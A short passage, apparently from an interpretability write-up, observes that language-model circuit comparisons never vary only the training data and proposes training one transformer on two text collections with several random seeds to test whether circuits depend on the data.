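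None of these language-model comparisons changes only the training data. The closest case comes from vision, where the low-level features mentioned earlier recurred in networks trained to recognise places. A direct test would be to train one transformer design on two different collections of text, with several random starts for each, and check whether circuits differ more between collections than between random starts on the same collection.
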